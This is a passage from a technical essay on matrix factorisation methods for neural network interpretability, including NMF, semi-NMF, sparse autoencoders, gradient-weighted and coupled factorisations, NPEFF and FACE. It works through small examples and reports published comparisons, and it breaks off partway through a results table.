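where the matrix E and the vector b are the encoder. Training adjusts E, b and H together to reduce the squared error, with a penalty or a limit on the number of active components. As a factorisation, a standard SAE is a sparse semi-NMF in which W must also be the output of the encoder. (Many SAEs add a constant vector to every reconstruction as well.)

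An encoder is faster than a solver because it needs one matrix multiplication for a new input instead of a search. However, it sets each coefficient without accounting for whether ReLU has changed the others. With the components (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the best coefficients for a new activation (1, 0, 0) would be 2/3 and −1/3 if negative values were allowed. An encoder with the corresponding weights computes these values, and ReLU changes the second to 0. The output is (0.67, 0), with a squared error of 0.56. A solver restricted to non-negative coefficients also sets the second to 0, but it lowers the first to 0.5, which reduces the error to 0.50.

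Another encoder could encode this input correctly, for example by computing the first coefficient as the average of neurons 1 and 2, but it would then return 1.5 instead of 1 at position 3. No single linear read-out followed by ReLU is correct for every input. Because the components are trained together with the encoder, they must also adapt to what the encoder can compute.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, comparisons suggest that the main advantage of SAEs over classical dictionary learning is fast inference, though their sparsity may be less than optimal. The review adds that the classical methods still find better components in some cases. However, they are slow, and the review recommends K-SVD mainly as a baseline or for small, fixed sets of activations.

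Some researchers map components onto a new image by multiplying its activations directly by the component weights, instead of using a solver or a trained encoder. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) do this in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, which studies how manipulated images change the components in image classifiers. For PCA this gives the right coefficients if they subtract the averages first, because the components are perpendicular and have unit length. NMF components can overlap. In the three-row example, position 1 contains none of (0, 1, 1), yet the product of the two is 1 because both involve neuron 2. The resulting map measures resemblance to a component rather than the component's share in the reconstruction.

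### How much the constraints cost

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, NMF and k-means on the penultimate layer of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. These are their results for one of the networks, ResNet50:

| | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Share of coefficients equal to zero | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
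| Instability of the components | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Distance from the original distribution | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Implausibility of single reconstructions | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

To measure instability, they refitted each method on different subsets of the images and calculated how much the matched components differed. The fourth row compares the distribution of all rebuilt activations with that of all the originals. The last row gives the distance from a rebuilt activation to the nearest real ones.

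The order of the reconstruction errors was predictable, because loosening a constraint can't make the best possible fit worse, and on non-negative data every k-means solution is also a permissible NMF. The size of the gaps is more informative. Requiring non-negative factors keeps components from cancelling and raised the relative error only slightly, by 0.03 in ResNet50 and EfficientNetV2 and by 0.02 in MobileNetV2.

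The three-row example may explain why PCA is unstable. When two directions account for nearly the same variance, changing a few images is enough to rotate them. Fel and colleagues also point out that PCA can miss a pattern that occurs in every image of a class. If every dog picture contains a dog's head, the head contributes little to the variance between pictures, and centring removes most of what remains.

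They conclude that NMF is the best compromise. I think these numbers alone support a weaker claim, since k-means is sparser and more stable in all three networks and matches NMF on plausibility in two. The argument for NMF rests more on the fact that it can combine several components in one image, and on earlier studies in which people found its components easy to interpret. The SAE appears in the formula and in a picture of the concepts found for the class "rabbit", but not in the numerical comparison.

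More recent work puts less emphasis on reconstruction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends NMF for naturally non-negative data, PCA for small problems and as a baseline, and SAEs for open-ended feature discovery. It cites benchmarks in which PCA did worse than most alternatives, including SAEs, at detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour, so a low squared error is evidently not enough for these uses. PCA did beat SAEs in some tests of locating information.

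The review also counts limited sparsity as a weakness of NMF, whereas Fel and colleagues liked its moderate sparsity. The number of components probably explains much of the disagreement. A k-means sparsity of 0.95 implies about 20 components, of which NMF leaves ten or so active. A person can look through that many, but not through the same proportion of 10,000 components.

Independent component analysis (ICA) instead requires the coefficients of different components to be statistically independent. Early studies of neural networks found it no more interpretable than SAEs. The review reports that Liu and Han (2026) obtained results comparable to those of SAEs and blamed the earlier failures on implementations that didn't suit the scale and statistics of activations. There are still good reasons to doubt that a network's features are independent, since fur and floppy ears, for example, tend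 to occur together.

### Activations with negative values

NMF suits layers that end in ReLU, but many other layers produce negative values. The activation function GELU, common in language models, has a minimum of about −0.17, and the hidden states that a language model passes from layer to layer have both positive and negative entries.

Plain NMF can't represent negative activations, because a product of non-negative matrices is non-negative. Its closest approximation to an activation of −2 is 0, which leaves a squared error of 4 at any rank. scikit-learn's NMF raises an error if the input matrix contains negative values.

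The simplest way to apply NMF to activations with negative values is to clip them, i.e. replace every negative value with zero before the factorisation. Mikriukov and colleagues do this for NMF, while their PCA uses the centred activations with both signs. Clipping changes nothing after a ReLU layer, but elsewhere it can make different activations identical. For example, (−2, 1) and (0, 1) both become (0, 1). The reported error doesn't include this loss, because the library compares WH with the clipped matrix. Negative entries in a matrix of gradients are as meaningful as positive ones, so clipping may remove half of what one wanted to explain.

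Sign-splitting gives each neuron two columns, one for the positive part of its activation and one for the size of the negative part, so −2 becomes (0, 2) and 3 becomes (3, 0). This loses no data, and NMF can then factorise the wider matrix. But NMF doesn't enforce the rule that at most one of a neuron's two columns can be nonzero. A component may have weight 3 in a neuron's positive column and 2 in its negative column, and these partly cancel when the columns are subtracted to recover the activation. NMF was supposed to prevent this cancellation. The loss also changes. If the true activation is 0 and both columns are reconstructed as 1, subtraction gives exactly the right activation, but the squared error on the split matrix is 2. A direction that the network uses with both signs also needs two components, one for each sign.

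Semi-NMF factorises the original matrix and allows negative entries only in the factor H. A component can therefore lower some neurons' activations while raising others, and its coefficient still measures how strongly it is present. The components are no longer purely additive, because one can cancel another's contribution to a neuron.

Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, show that the best semi-NMF with k components fits at least as well as the best unconstrained factorisation with k − 1, so one extra component is enough to make up for the remaining constraint. Their proof takes any unconstrained factorisation and adds a component equal to minus the sum of the others, with coefficients that start at zero. All the components then sum to zero, so adding the same number to every coefficient in a row does not change the product,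 and a large enough number makes all the row's coefficients non-negative.

In the example, position 2 had coefficients 0.5 and −0.5 on the SVD directions (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The extra component is (−2, −2, 0), and its coefficient starts at 0. Adding 0.5 to all three coefficients makes them 1, 0 and 0.5, which are non-negative and give the same vector as before: (1, 2, 1) + 0.5 × (−2, −2, 0) = (0, 1, 1).

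Semi-NMF can often reach the same squared error as the truncated SVD without the extra component. This holds when A is non-negative and its rows can't be split into groups that share no active neurons, because the leading SVD component then has a positive coefficient in every row. We can add multiples of these coefficients to those of the other components until all are non-negative, and adjust H to compensate. This is how the SVD directions became (0, 2, 2) and (1, 0, −1).

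The semi-NMF constraint is weak, so many different sets of components may fit equally well, and the result then depends on the starting point or a further penalty. Gillis and Kumar show that finding the best semi-NMF is NP-hard even with a single component, and that for some matrices no best one exists because the fit can always be improved a little further. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that factorisation work on neural activations has nonetheless largely used semi-NMF, partly because the preprocessing that NMF needs may distort the structure of the activations.

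### Factorising weights

The same constraints apply when the matrix holds a network's weights, the fixed numbers that connect one neuron to another. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) recommends "one-sided NMF" for viewing them quickly. A neuron in a convolutional layer has one weight for each input channel at each position of a small window. With a 5 × 5 window, these weights form a matrix with 25 rows and one column per channel. Voss and colleagues reduce the channels to three components and show their strengths at each position as red, green and blue.

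The pictures give little information about a neuron's function, but they make spatial patterns easy to spot. In networks that average over the whole image after the last convolutional layer, the method revealed horizontal bands in the weights of the last few layers.

Weights can be negative, so the name presumably means that only one of the two factors has to be non-negative. The main text doesn't specify which, but one of its examples suggests it is the components. High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond where fine texture meets a smooth area. Each prefers a limited range of orientations, and together they cover the full circle, according to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*.

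Voss and colleagues factorised the weights that connect six of these detectors in GoogLeNet to an earlier layer, conv2d2, and obtained two factors. One consists of neurons for high-frequency patterns, with leading weights from 0.93 to 0.55, and the other of neurons for low-frequency patterns, with leading weights from 0.44 to 0.34. High frequencies usually excite a detector on one side and inhibit it on the other, and low frequencies do the reverse. If the components are non-negative, as these leading weights suggest, the coefficients must include both positive and negative values, which would make this semi-NMF with the roles of W and H exchanged.

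This explanation is compact. All six detectors use the same two factors and differ mainly in where they respond to each one, so a reader who understands the two factors can understand each detector as an arrangement of them.

The approach works less well on boundary detectors, which respond to changes from high to low frequency as well as from low to high. The basic factorisation puts the detectors for both directions into one component, making it hard to analyse. Voss and colleagues list this problem, that a component can be as mixed as the neurons it was meant to clarify, as the first of three drawbacks.

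The second is that one can no longer follow each component separately through the activation functions, because ReLU acts on a neuron's total input. If one component adds 2 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 3, the neuron outputs 0, although the first component alone would have produced 2. Factorising activations has the same problem when one traces a component into the next layer.

The third drawback appears when one studies more than a few neurons. Each factorisation has its own components, so the description of one neuron doesn't connect to the description of the next. Voss and colleagues say that one has to convert the components back into neurons to build a picture of the whole model.

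## Changing the objective by changing the matrix

A routine that minimises only squared error can still serve other objectives, because the user chooses the matrix it factorises. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes this as a way to "hack" standard libraries. The simplest method is to rescale the matrix before factorising it and undo the scaling afterwards.

### Weighting neurons by scaling their columns

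Suppose errors on some neurons matter more than errors on others. Multiply each column c of A by a positive number d_c, factorise the result, and divide the columns of the component matrix by the same numbers. In matrix form, D is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, the library factorises AD into W and H′, and the components to keep are H = H′D⁻¹. Then

‖AD − WH′‖² = ‖(A − WH)D‖² = sum over all p and c of d_c² · (A[p, c] − (WH)[p, c])²

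The solver minimises the left side, so it also minimises the weighted error on the right. Tripling a column makes errors on that neuron count nine times as much. Varoquaux's advice on the scikit-learn mailing list was a special case, with d_c equal to one over the uncertainty of column c. The identity also works for NMF, because dividing by positive numbers doesn't change any signs.

For example, a layer might have two neurons and the output 0.1a₁ + 20a₂. If its activations on four inputs are (10, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (0, 1), the outputs are 1, 20, 1 and 20. With k = 1, the plain factorisation keeps neuron 1 and drops neuron 2, because this leaves an error of only 1 on each of two inputs. But the output on those inputs falls from 20 to 0. With the gradient, 0.1 and 20, on the diagonal of D, the rows of AD are (1, 0), (0, 20), (1, 0) and (0, 20), and the best single component consists of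 neuron 2.

| | Plain factorisation | Scaled by the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron in the component | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error in the activations | 2 | 200 |
| Squared error in the output | 800 | 2 |

Scaling by the gradient also removes the effect of a ReLU neuron's arbitrary scale. If we rescale the neuron's weights so that its activations become ten times as large but the network still computes the same function, its gradient becomes a tenth as large. The neuron's column in AD therefore stays the same, so the original and rescaled networks give the same coefficients, and their components differ only in the scale of that neuron's entry.

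D should contain the absolute values of the gradients, since gradients can be negative and their sign doesn't affect the squared error. If a neuron's gradient is zero, its scaled column is all zeros and the final division is impossible, but that neuron's weights can still be found by fitting its original column to the finished W. Penalties on the components apply to H′, not H. With another `beta_loss`, scaling a column by d multiplies its loss by d^β, so entrywise KL weights the neuron by d instead of d², and scaling has no effect on the Itakura–Saito loss.

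Rows can be weighted in the same way. Multiplying row p by a number r_p weights the squared errors on that input by r_p², and dividing row p of W by r_p afterwards restores the coefficients for the original row. A user can scale every row to unit length so that a few images with large activations don't dominate the fit, or raise the weight of rare inputs such as the unusual CoinRun frames.

### Weights that differ from entry to entry

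Scaling rows and columns can only produce weights that are a row weight times a column weight. Suppose the weights for two neurons should be 4 and 1 on one input, and 1 and 4 on another. In a two-by-two table of row weights times column weights, the entries on each diagonal multiply to the same number. Here the diagonals give 16 and 1, so no scaling produces these weights.

Gradients usually produce tables like this one, because a neuron's effect on the output depends on which later neurons are active. A rough compromise is to set d_c to the root mean square of the neuron's gradients over all inputs. But a neuron with a gradient of 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest then has a weight of 1 on every input.

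Let V be a matrix of weights the same size as A, for example the squared gradients. The error to minimise is now the sum of V[p, c] · (A[p, c] − (WH)[p, c])². Srebro and Jaakkola (2003), in *Weighted Low-Rank Approximations*, show how to do this by calling an unweighted solver repeatedly. Divide V by its largest entry so that all weights lie between 0 and 1, and let X be the current product WH. Each round has two steps:

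1. Build a filled-in matrix, V × A + (1 − V) × X, entry by entry.
2. Factorise it at rank k without weights, and let the new product replace X.

An entry with weight 1 keeps its real activation, while an entry with weight 0 is set to its current reconstruction, so it doesn't pull the next fit away from that value. Weights in between give a weighted average of the two, so an activation of 10 with a weight of 0.1 and a current reconstruction of 4 becomes 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

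The loop comes from a missing-data argument. In a hundred copies of the matrix, an entry with weight 0.1 would be visible in ten and missing from the other ninety. Filling the gaps with the current estimate, averaging the copies and refitting gives exactly the two steps above. The loop can also be justified with a substitute function, as Lee and Seung did for their updates. The function is V × (A − new X)² + (1 − V) × (old X − new X)², summed over all entries. It equals the weighted error when new X equals old X, is never smaller than the weighted error, and differs only by a constant from the unweighted error on the filled-in matrix. Any step that lowers the unweighted error therefore lowers the weighted error by at least as much. The argument doesn't depend on the SVD, so the loop also works for NMF, provided that each call starts from the current factors.

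Someone willing to write a solver can put the weights into the multiplicative updates instead. *Algorithms for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization on Noisy Data With Negative Values* (2023) credits Zhu with this version:

H ← H × (Wᵀ(V × A)) / (Wᵀ(V × WH))

W ← W × ((V × A)Hᵀ) / ((V × WH)Hᵀ)

The sign × again means entry-by-entry multiplication. *Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2017), a paper on astronomical images, gives the same updates but calls V the variance. These formulas give more weight to data entries with larger values in V, so a user who wants to discount noisy entries should set V to one over the variance.

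To compare the two procedures, suppose a single neuron has activations 10 and 2 on two inputs, with gradients 1 and 3, and the only component has a fixed coefficient of 1 on both inputs. Without weights, the best value for the neuron in that component is the average, 6. With the squared gradients 1 and 9 as weights, it is (1 × 10 + 9 × 2)/10 = 2.8. The multiplicative update reaches 2.8 in one step, while the fill-in loop goes from 6 to 4.2, then to 3.4, and gradually approaches 2.8.

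Small weights slow the loop down further. If X starts at zero and the rank is high enough not to limit the fit, the reconstruction of an entry with weight v is still missing a fraction (1 − v)^t of the entry's value after t rounds. A neuron whose gradient is a tenth of the largest has a weight of 0.01, so its reconstruction takes 69 rounds to reach half the correct value.

Weights also make the problem harder. Without weights or sign constraints, every local minimum is a global one, which is part of why the SVD works so well. Srebro and Jaakkola show that this is no longer true with general weights. For the matrix [1, 1.1; 1, −1] with k = 1, a second, worse local minimum appears as the weights on the diagonal grow. Adding a component to the best solution with k components may also not give the best solution with k + 1.

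The starting point therefore matters. Starting from A works reasonably well if no weight is close to zero. Starting from zero works if few weights are close to zero, but when many are, the reconstruction often comes out too small. Srebro and Jaakkola had more success starting from zero at full rank and lowering the rank by one in each round.

They tested the loop on matrices of 1,000 × 30 entries, built from three components plus noise. When the noise variance differed by up to a factor of 100 between entries, weighting each entry by one over its variance generally made the error more than twenty times smaller than with a plain SVD. When the variances were within a factor of two, the improvement was about 10%. When the noise was very strong, the loop often stopped at a poor local minimum, and a gradient-based method did far better.

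These results assume that the right weights are known, but it is less clear what they are for a neural network. The squared gradient is a good weight only for small errors. For example, if ReLU has switched off a neuron in the next layer, the gradient through it is zero, even though a large reconstruction error could switch it back on.

Low weights also let the reconstruction take extreme values. Srebro and Jaakkola predicted joke ratings, with weight 1 for observed ratings and 0 for missing ones. The weighted fit beat three unweighted alternatives on held-out ratings, but it started overfitting at a much lower rank, because extreme values in the missing entries helped it match the observed ones. Extreme values on neurons with small gradients could greatly change a network's output.

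### Errors that cancel in the next layer

Entrywise weights treat each neuron's error separately, so they don't account for errors that cancel in the next layer's inputs. To include cancellation, let each column of J contain one next-layer neuron's weights on the present layer. The squared error in the next layer's inputs is then ‖(A − WH)J‖². If J is square and invertible, it seems natural to factorise AJ and then multiply the components by J⁻¹, as with column scaling.

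Factorising AJ doesn't work with NMF, which requires a non-negative matrix, because multiplying by J can introduce negative entries. Suppose the next layer has two neurons, which compute a₁ − a₂ and a₁ + 2a₂. The activations (1, 3) then become (−2, 7). Even if AJ had no negative entries, a non-negative component such as (1, 0) would become (2/3, −1/3) when mapped back to the original activation space. The solver has to keep H non-negative while measuring the error after multiplication by J, and scikit-learn has no option for this.

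The SVD and semi-NMF can both use AJ without difficulty. J affects only the components, which semi-NMF already allows to have either sign. A single output causes a different problem, because J and AJ then have only one column each. One component can rebuild AJ perfectly while leaving most of its weights on the neurons undetermined.

### Factorising gradients or attributions

Instead of using gradients as weights, one can factorise the gradient matrix G itself, or the matrix of attributions T = A × G.

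If the gradient is the same on every input, T = AD, where D contains the gradient. Factorising the attributions is then equivalent to column scaling, apart from signs, and the four-input example gives the same component as before. If the gradient varies between inputs, factorising the attributions can give different components from a weighted factorisation of the activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on two images, but a gradient of 3 on one and −3 on the other. A weighted factorisation of the activations needs one component for this neuron. The attributions are 6 and −6, so with non-negative coefficients they need two components, one for images where the neuron raises the output and one for images where it lowers it.

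Different activations can also give the same attribution. An activation of 2 with a gradient of 3 and an activation of 6 with a gradient of 1 both give an attribution of 6. An attribution component therefore groups neurons that contribute to the output in fixed proportions, whether or not their activations have fixed proportions.

Lee and Seung's updates fail on signed matrices like G and T, because the numerator WᵀA can be negative and produce negative weights. Sign-splitting avoids this by putting positive and negative entries in separate columns. It suits attributions better than activations, because a reader may want to see support and opposition separately. Semi-NMF is the alternative if doubling the columns makes the matrix too large.

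A component of A is a pattern of activations, so one can add it to the layer, remove it, or generate an image that excites it. One cannot do this with a component of T, because its entries are contributions measured in points of the output. In the Labrador network, where the score is 3a₁ + 0.1a₂ + 4a₃, suppose a component assigns 6 points to the ear neuron and 1 to the grass neuron. Adding 6 and 1 to their activations would raise the score by 18.1, not 7.

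Dividing the contributions by the gradients gives the right activations, 2 and 10, but only because the Labrador network's gradient never changes. In GoogLeNet, the same component would correspond to different activations at every position, and division could not recover the activations where a gradient is zero. One workaround is to keep W from the factorisation of T and find the H that makes WH closest to A. This shows which activations accompany each component, but may include activations that have no effect on the output.

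Components of G describe how sensitive the output is to each neuron, so inactive neurons can dominate them, as the snout neuron does in the Labrador example. Adding a small enough multiple of the gradient itself to the activations raises the output, but it may produce a pattern of activations that never occurs on real inputs.

### NPEFF and per-example Fisher information

The gradients so far measure how one chosen output depends on the activations of one layer. Matena and Raffel, in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, use gradients with respect to the model's parameters and cover all possible outputs at once. Their method, NPEFF, describes each example x by its Fisher information matrix:

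F(x) = average over answers y of g(y)g(y)ᵀ

Here g(y) is the gradient of the log-probability of answer y, and the average weights each answer by its probability under the model. A small change δ in the parameters shifts the model's predictions by a divergence of roughly ½δᵀF(x)δ. Suppose two answers are equally likely and one parameter adds directly to the log-odds between them. Then F is 0.25, and raising the parameter by 0.2 should give a divergence of ½ × 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.005, which is close to the exact value of 0.00499.

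NPEFF approximates the matrix of example i by a mixture with non-negative coefficients,

F(xᵢ) ≈ W[i, 1] · h₁h₁ᵀ + … + W[i, k] · h_k h_kᵀ,

and minimises the total squared error. If we flatten each Fisher matrix into a row, this is semi-NMF with one more constraint: every component must be the product of a vector with its own transpose. Standard libraries don't offer this constraint, so Matena and Raffel wrote a solver that alternates a multiplicative update for the coefficients with a gradient step for the vectors. They also scale each Fisher matrix to the same size, because otherwise a few atypical examples dominate the error. A full Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every parameter of the model, far too many to store, so they compress the gradients to between about 8,000 and 16,000 numbers by random projection and never build the matrices.

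They applied NPEFF to SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, on four tasks ranging from movie-review sentiment to trivia questions. They report that it was better than sparse autoencoders and gradient clustering at separating behaviours with several causes. Clustering is at a disadvantage here because it puts each example into a single group. G-NPEFF, a version that needs less computation, uses only the gradient for the model's most likely answer. It performed similarly when there were few possible answers, but when there were many, it missed factors that influenced the less likely ones. Other methods that factorise gradients for a single output are likely to have the same limitation.

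One can test whether the model uses a component by changing the parameters along its vector h. In an earlier version of the work, Matena and Raffel did this with two models. The predictions changed more on a component's top examples than on random ones, with a median ratio of 7.64 for a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another and 4.81 for an image classifier. Any parameter change tends to affect predictions more on examples with larger Fisher matrices, but the differences in size were usually too small to explain these ratios. However, they tried moving both ways along each vector and reported the more selective result, which raises the ratios somewhat.

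That version also included an artificial transformer that ran a known program. The 128 top examples for a component all shared a concept from the program for 30 of the components in a 32-component run, and for 92 in a 128-component run. This is good evidence that NPEFF can recover the concepts a model actually uses, at least when the model follows a simple program.

### Stacking matrices that share a factor

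Stacking the matrices of many images on top of one another gives them common components. Placing matrices side by side gives them common coefficients instead. Let A₁ and A₂ be the activations of two layers, with one row for each input in the same order. Squared error is a sum over entries, so

‖[A₁, A₂] − W[H₁, H₂]‖² = ‖A₁ − WH₁‖² + ‖A₂ − WH₂‖²

A coupled factorisation fits both layers' activations, A₁ and A₂, with one shared W. Ordinary NMF of the wide matrix [A₁, A₂] does this without changing the solver, and the user then splits H into H₁ and H₂. Multiplying A₂ by √λ beforehand gives the second layer a weight of λ, and dividing H₂ by √λ afterwards restores its scale.

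The same method can balance activations (A), gradients (G) and attributions (T) by stacking the three matrices side by side with chosen weights. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests balancing them but doesn't say how. G and T can contain negative values, so this requires semi-NMF or sign-splitting.

Saini and Papalexakis (2018), in *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network*, couple the pixels of the input images with the activations of several layers. Each row of the stacked matrix is a whole image, and each column is a pixel or a neuron at a fixed position. Every component therefore links a group of images to an average picture and a set of neurons in each layer. They write the objective as a sum of squared errors, one for each colour channel and each layer, with a factor shared across all of them. By the identity above, this is plain NMF of the stacked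 matrix. Their updates are also the same as Lee and Seung's, because multiplying the stacked matrices sums the matrix products over pixels and layers.

The workshop paper applies the coupled factorisation to small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits on 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training data. Accuracy rose from 83% to 95% as the amount of data increased. At every rank from 10 to 50, the factorisation had a lower error for the networks trained on less data. The same pattern appeared when the networks were trained on only some of the digits, and with a modified AlexNet, a larger image classifier. The paper concludes that poor training leads to activations with a lower effective rank, which would make it possible to compare networks without labels.

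They call this work very preliminary. Their measure, root-mean-square error, also falls if a network's activations are smaller, so a relative error would have been more convincing. The singular values of the deeper layer differed clearly between the well-trained and poorly trained networks, which does support their explanation.

In *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Saini and Papalexakis applied the method to ResNet-18, a larger classifier trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset. They coupled the pixels with three layers over 3,000 images and used 20 components. Many components matched broader categories that the training had not used, such as trees, insects, flowers and people. Components shared fewer neurons in the deeper layers. *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks* (Saini and Papalexakis, 2020) reports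 similar results for a second network, VGG-11.

These later papers add penalties on squared entries to the objective. scikit-learn's L2 penalties can reproduce them if the pixels and all layers share the same penalty, as they did in the main ResNet-18 experiment. A variant that gives each layer's weights unit length needs its own code. When Saini and Papalexakis changed the coefficient penalty from 0.001 to 1, the similarities between images barely changed, scoring 0.95 or 0.96 out of 1 on a standard measure of agreement.

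Including pixels makes the components easy to look at but harder to attribute to the network. The component for mountains and castles had an average picture with blue at the top, green in the middle and red at the bottom. In another experiment, a network trained on ten classes received CIFAR-100 images, and one component grouped dolphins, whales and plains. A sensitivity test linked it to the classes ship, airplane and bird, which Saini and Papalexakis note all tend to appear against a blue background. The test suggests the network responds to that background, but blue pixels alone could have produced the group of images. Factorising the pixels alone would be a useful comparison.

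The layout of the matrix has disadvantages too. Because each position has a separate column, a dog on the left of an image and the same dog on the right share few columns. A layer with many neurons or large activations can also dominate the shared coefficients unless the user scales it down. Shared coefficients only show that neurons in different layers are active on the same images, not that the earlier ones cause the later ones to fire.

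### Splitting activations to match a later layer

Olah and colleagues connected layers differently, by using the effect of one layer on another. They wanted the groups of an earlier layer to combine naturally into those of a later one. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls such factorisations compatible and obtains them by altering the earlier layer's matrix.

If the later layer already has N groups, we can split each activation in the earlier layer into N entries, one per group. The entries add up to the activation and are proportional to the absolute values of its attributions to the groups. With two groups, an activation of 6 with attributions 2 and −4 becomes 2 and 4. Each channel now has N columns instead of one, so a layer with 528 channels and six later groups gives a matrix with 3,168 columns. After factorising this matrix, we add up the N copies of each channel in H to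 get ordinary components.

For example, a channel might have an activation of 6 at two positions, but affect only the first later group at one position and only the second at the other. In the original matrix the two positions look the same, and one component describes both. After splitting, they become (6, 0) and (0, 6), and an exact fit needs two components. The factorisation therefore tends to separate uses of a channel that matter to different later groups.

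Adding the copies can increase the squared error, but only up to a limit. If the errors on the N copies of an entry are e₁, …, e_N, the error after adding them is their sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(e₁ + … + e_N)² ≤ N · (e₁² + … + e_N²)

Summing over all entries shows that the squared error on the original matrix is at most N times the squared error on the split one. Suppose an activation of 6 is split into 2 and 4, so N = 2. If the factorisation rebuilds these entries as 1 and 3, the squared error on the split matrix is 1 + 1 = 2. The rebuilt activation is 4, so the squared error on the original is (6 − 4)² = 4, which equals the bound. If it rebuilds them as 3 and 3, the split error is again 2, but the two errors cancel and the original error is zero.

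The method ignores the signs of attributions, so an activation that excites a later group gets the same split as one that inhibits it equally strongly. Separate copies for positive and negative attributions would fix this, but would double the number of columns and raise the limit from N to 2N. The split also depends only on the proportions between attributions. An activation of 6 with attributions of 0.002 and −0.004 becomes 2 and 4, so it counts as much in the fit as one with a thousand times the effect. Splitting changes which activations are grouped together, but unlike scaling by the gradient, it doesn't give more weight to the important ones.

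Olah and colleagues weren't confident that this was the best way to formalise compatibility, and wrote that they wouldn't be surprised if later work replaced it.

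## Objectives that measure the effect on the network's output

Weighting a matrix by gradients only predicts how an error will affect the output. A more direct objective is output divergence, the change in the network's predictions when it runs on the rebuilt activations. Standard libraries can't compute this, so users have to write their own solver.

### Output divergence and its local form

Let a be one row of A, â the matching row of WH, and δ = â − a the error. The later layers turn a into logits, one score for each class or possible next word, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p. The rebuilt activations give probabilities q. The output divergence for this input is

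KL(p‖q) = sum over classes y of p_y · log(p_y / q_y)

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when the predictions p and q agree, and it grows without limit as q's probability for a class that is likely under p approaches zero.

In the invented Labrador network, suppose the score 3a₁ + 0.1a₂ + 4a₃ is the log-odds of "Labrador retriever", the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the probability of everything else. The original score of 7 then means a probability of 99.91%. Rebuilding the grass activation of 10 as 9 gives a divergence of 0.0000047, while rebuilding the ear activation of 2 as 1 gives 0.0145. The second divergence is about 3,000 times the first, although both mistakes have a squared error of 1.

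For small errors the divergence has a simpler form. If ε is the vector of changes in the logits, substituting the softmax formula into the definition gives

KL(p‖q) = log(sum of p_y · exp(ε_y)) − sum of p_y · ε_y

Expanding this to second order makes the first-order terms cancel, as they must at a minimum, and leaves half the variance of the ε's under the probabilities p. To first order ε = Jδ, where the Jacobian J has one row per logit, one column per neuron, and gradients as its entries. Therefore

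KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. F is the Fisher information that Matena and Raffel used, with activations in place of parameters. Its off-diagonal entries account for errors that cancel between neurons, which fixed neuron weights can't do.

With two classes, the variance is p(1 − p) times the squared change in the log-odds. This factor is 0.25 at a prediction of 50% and 0.0099 at 99%, so the same change in the log-odds counts about 25 times as much at 50% as at 99%. A factorisation with this objective will therefore mostly describe what matters near the decision boundary, and may not suit someone who wants to know how the network represents a typical, confidently classified dog.

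The ratio of 25 applies only to small errors. If a reconstruction lowers the log-odds by 6, the divergence is 2.31 for the 50% example and 1.55 for the 99% example, whose probability falls to 20%. The local form gives 4.5 and 0.18. At small k, where errors are large, computing the divergence itself is safer.

Errors of the same size can have very different effects in real language models. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) added random errors to the outputs of MLP layers and measured the change in the model's next-token loss. This change was only weakly correlated with the length of the error vector, and it varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the error's direction. The product of the error and the gradient of the loss was generally a better predictor, especially in later layers and for smaller errors.

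Their predictor is linear in the error δ and the local form δᵀFδ is quadratic, but the two are closely related. If g_y is the gradient of the log-probability of token y, then δᵀFδ is the average of (g_y · δ)² over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient for the token that actually came next gives one sample of the quantity being averaged.

### Adding output divergence to NMF

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add output divergence to the usual objective of NMF:

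½‖A − WH‖² + λ · KL(p‖q), with W and H non-negative

The number λ sets the weight of the divergence. Suppose an input has activations 1 and 2 on two neurons, and the only component has weight 1 on both, so only its coefficient w can be adjusted. Squared error alone gives w = 1.5. Suppose also that only neuron 1 affects the prediction, with a gradient of 2 on the log-odds, and that the prediction is 50%. F then has the entry 0.25 × 2² = 1 for neuron 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the local form gives w = (3 + λ)/(2 + λ). With λ = 10, w is 1.08, which reconstructs neuron 1 more accurately than before and neuron 2 less accurately. If the prediction were 99%, the same λ would only lower w to 1.42.

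FACE explains one class at a time. For each class, Bhusal and colleagues took at least 1,000 images that the network classified correctly, cut them into crops 64 pixels wide, and averaged the last convolutional layer's activations over each crop to get one row of A per crop. Only a linear layer separates these averages from the logits. They used the image classifiers ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, with ten classes from ImageNet, five from the photograph collection COCO, and four attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They always set the rank to 25.

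They compared FACE with CRAFT and ICE, two methods that apply NMF without consulting the output. The results are averages over five runs:

| | Squared error: ICE | CRAFT | FACE | Output divergence: ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.117 | 0.191 | 0.180 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.462 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
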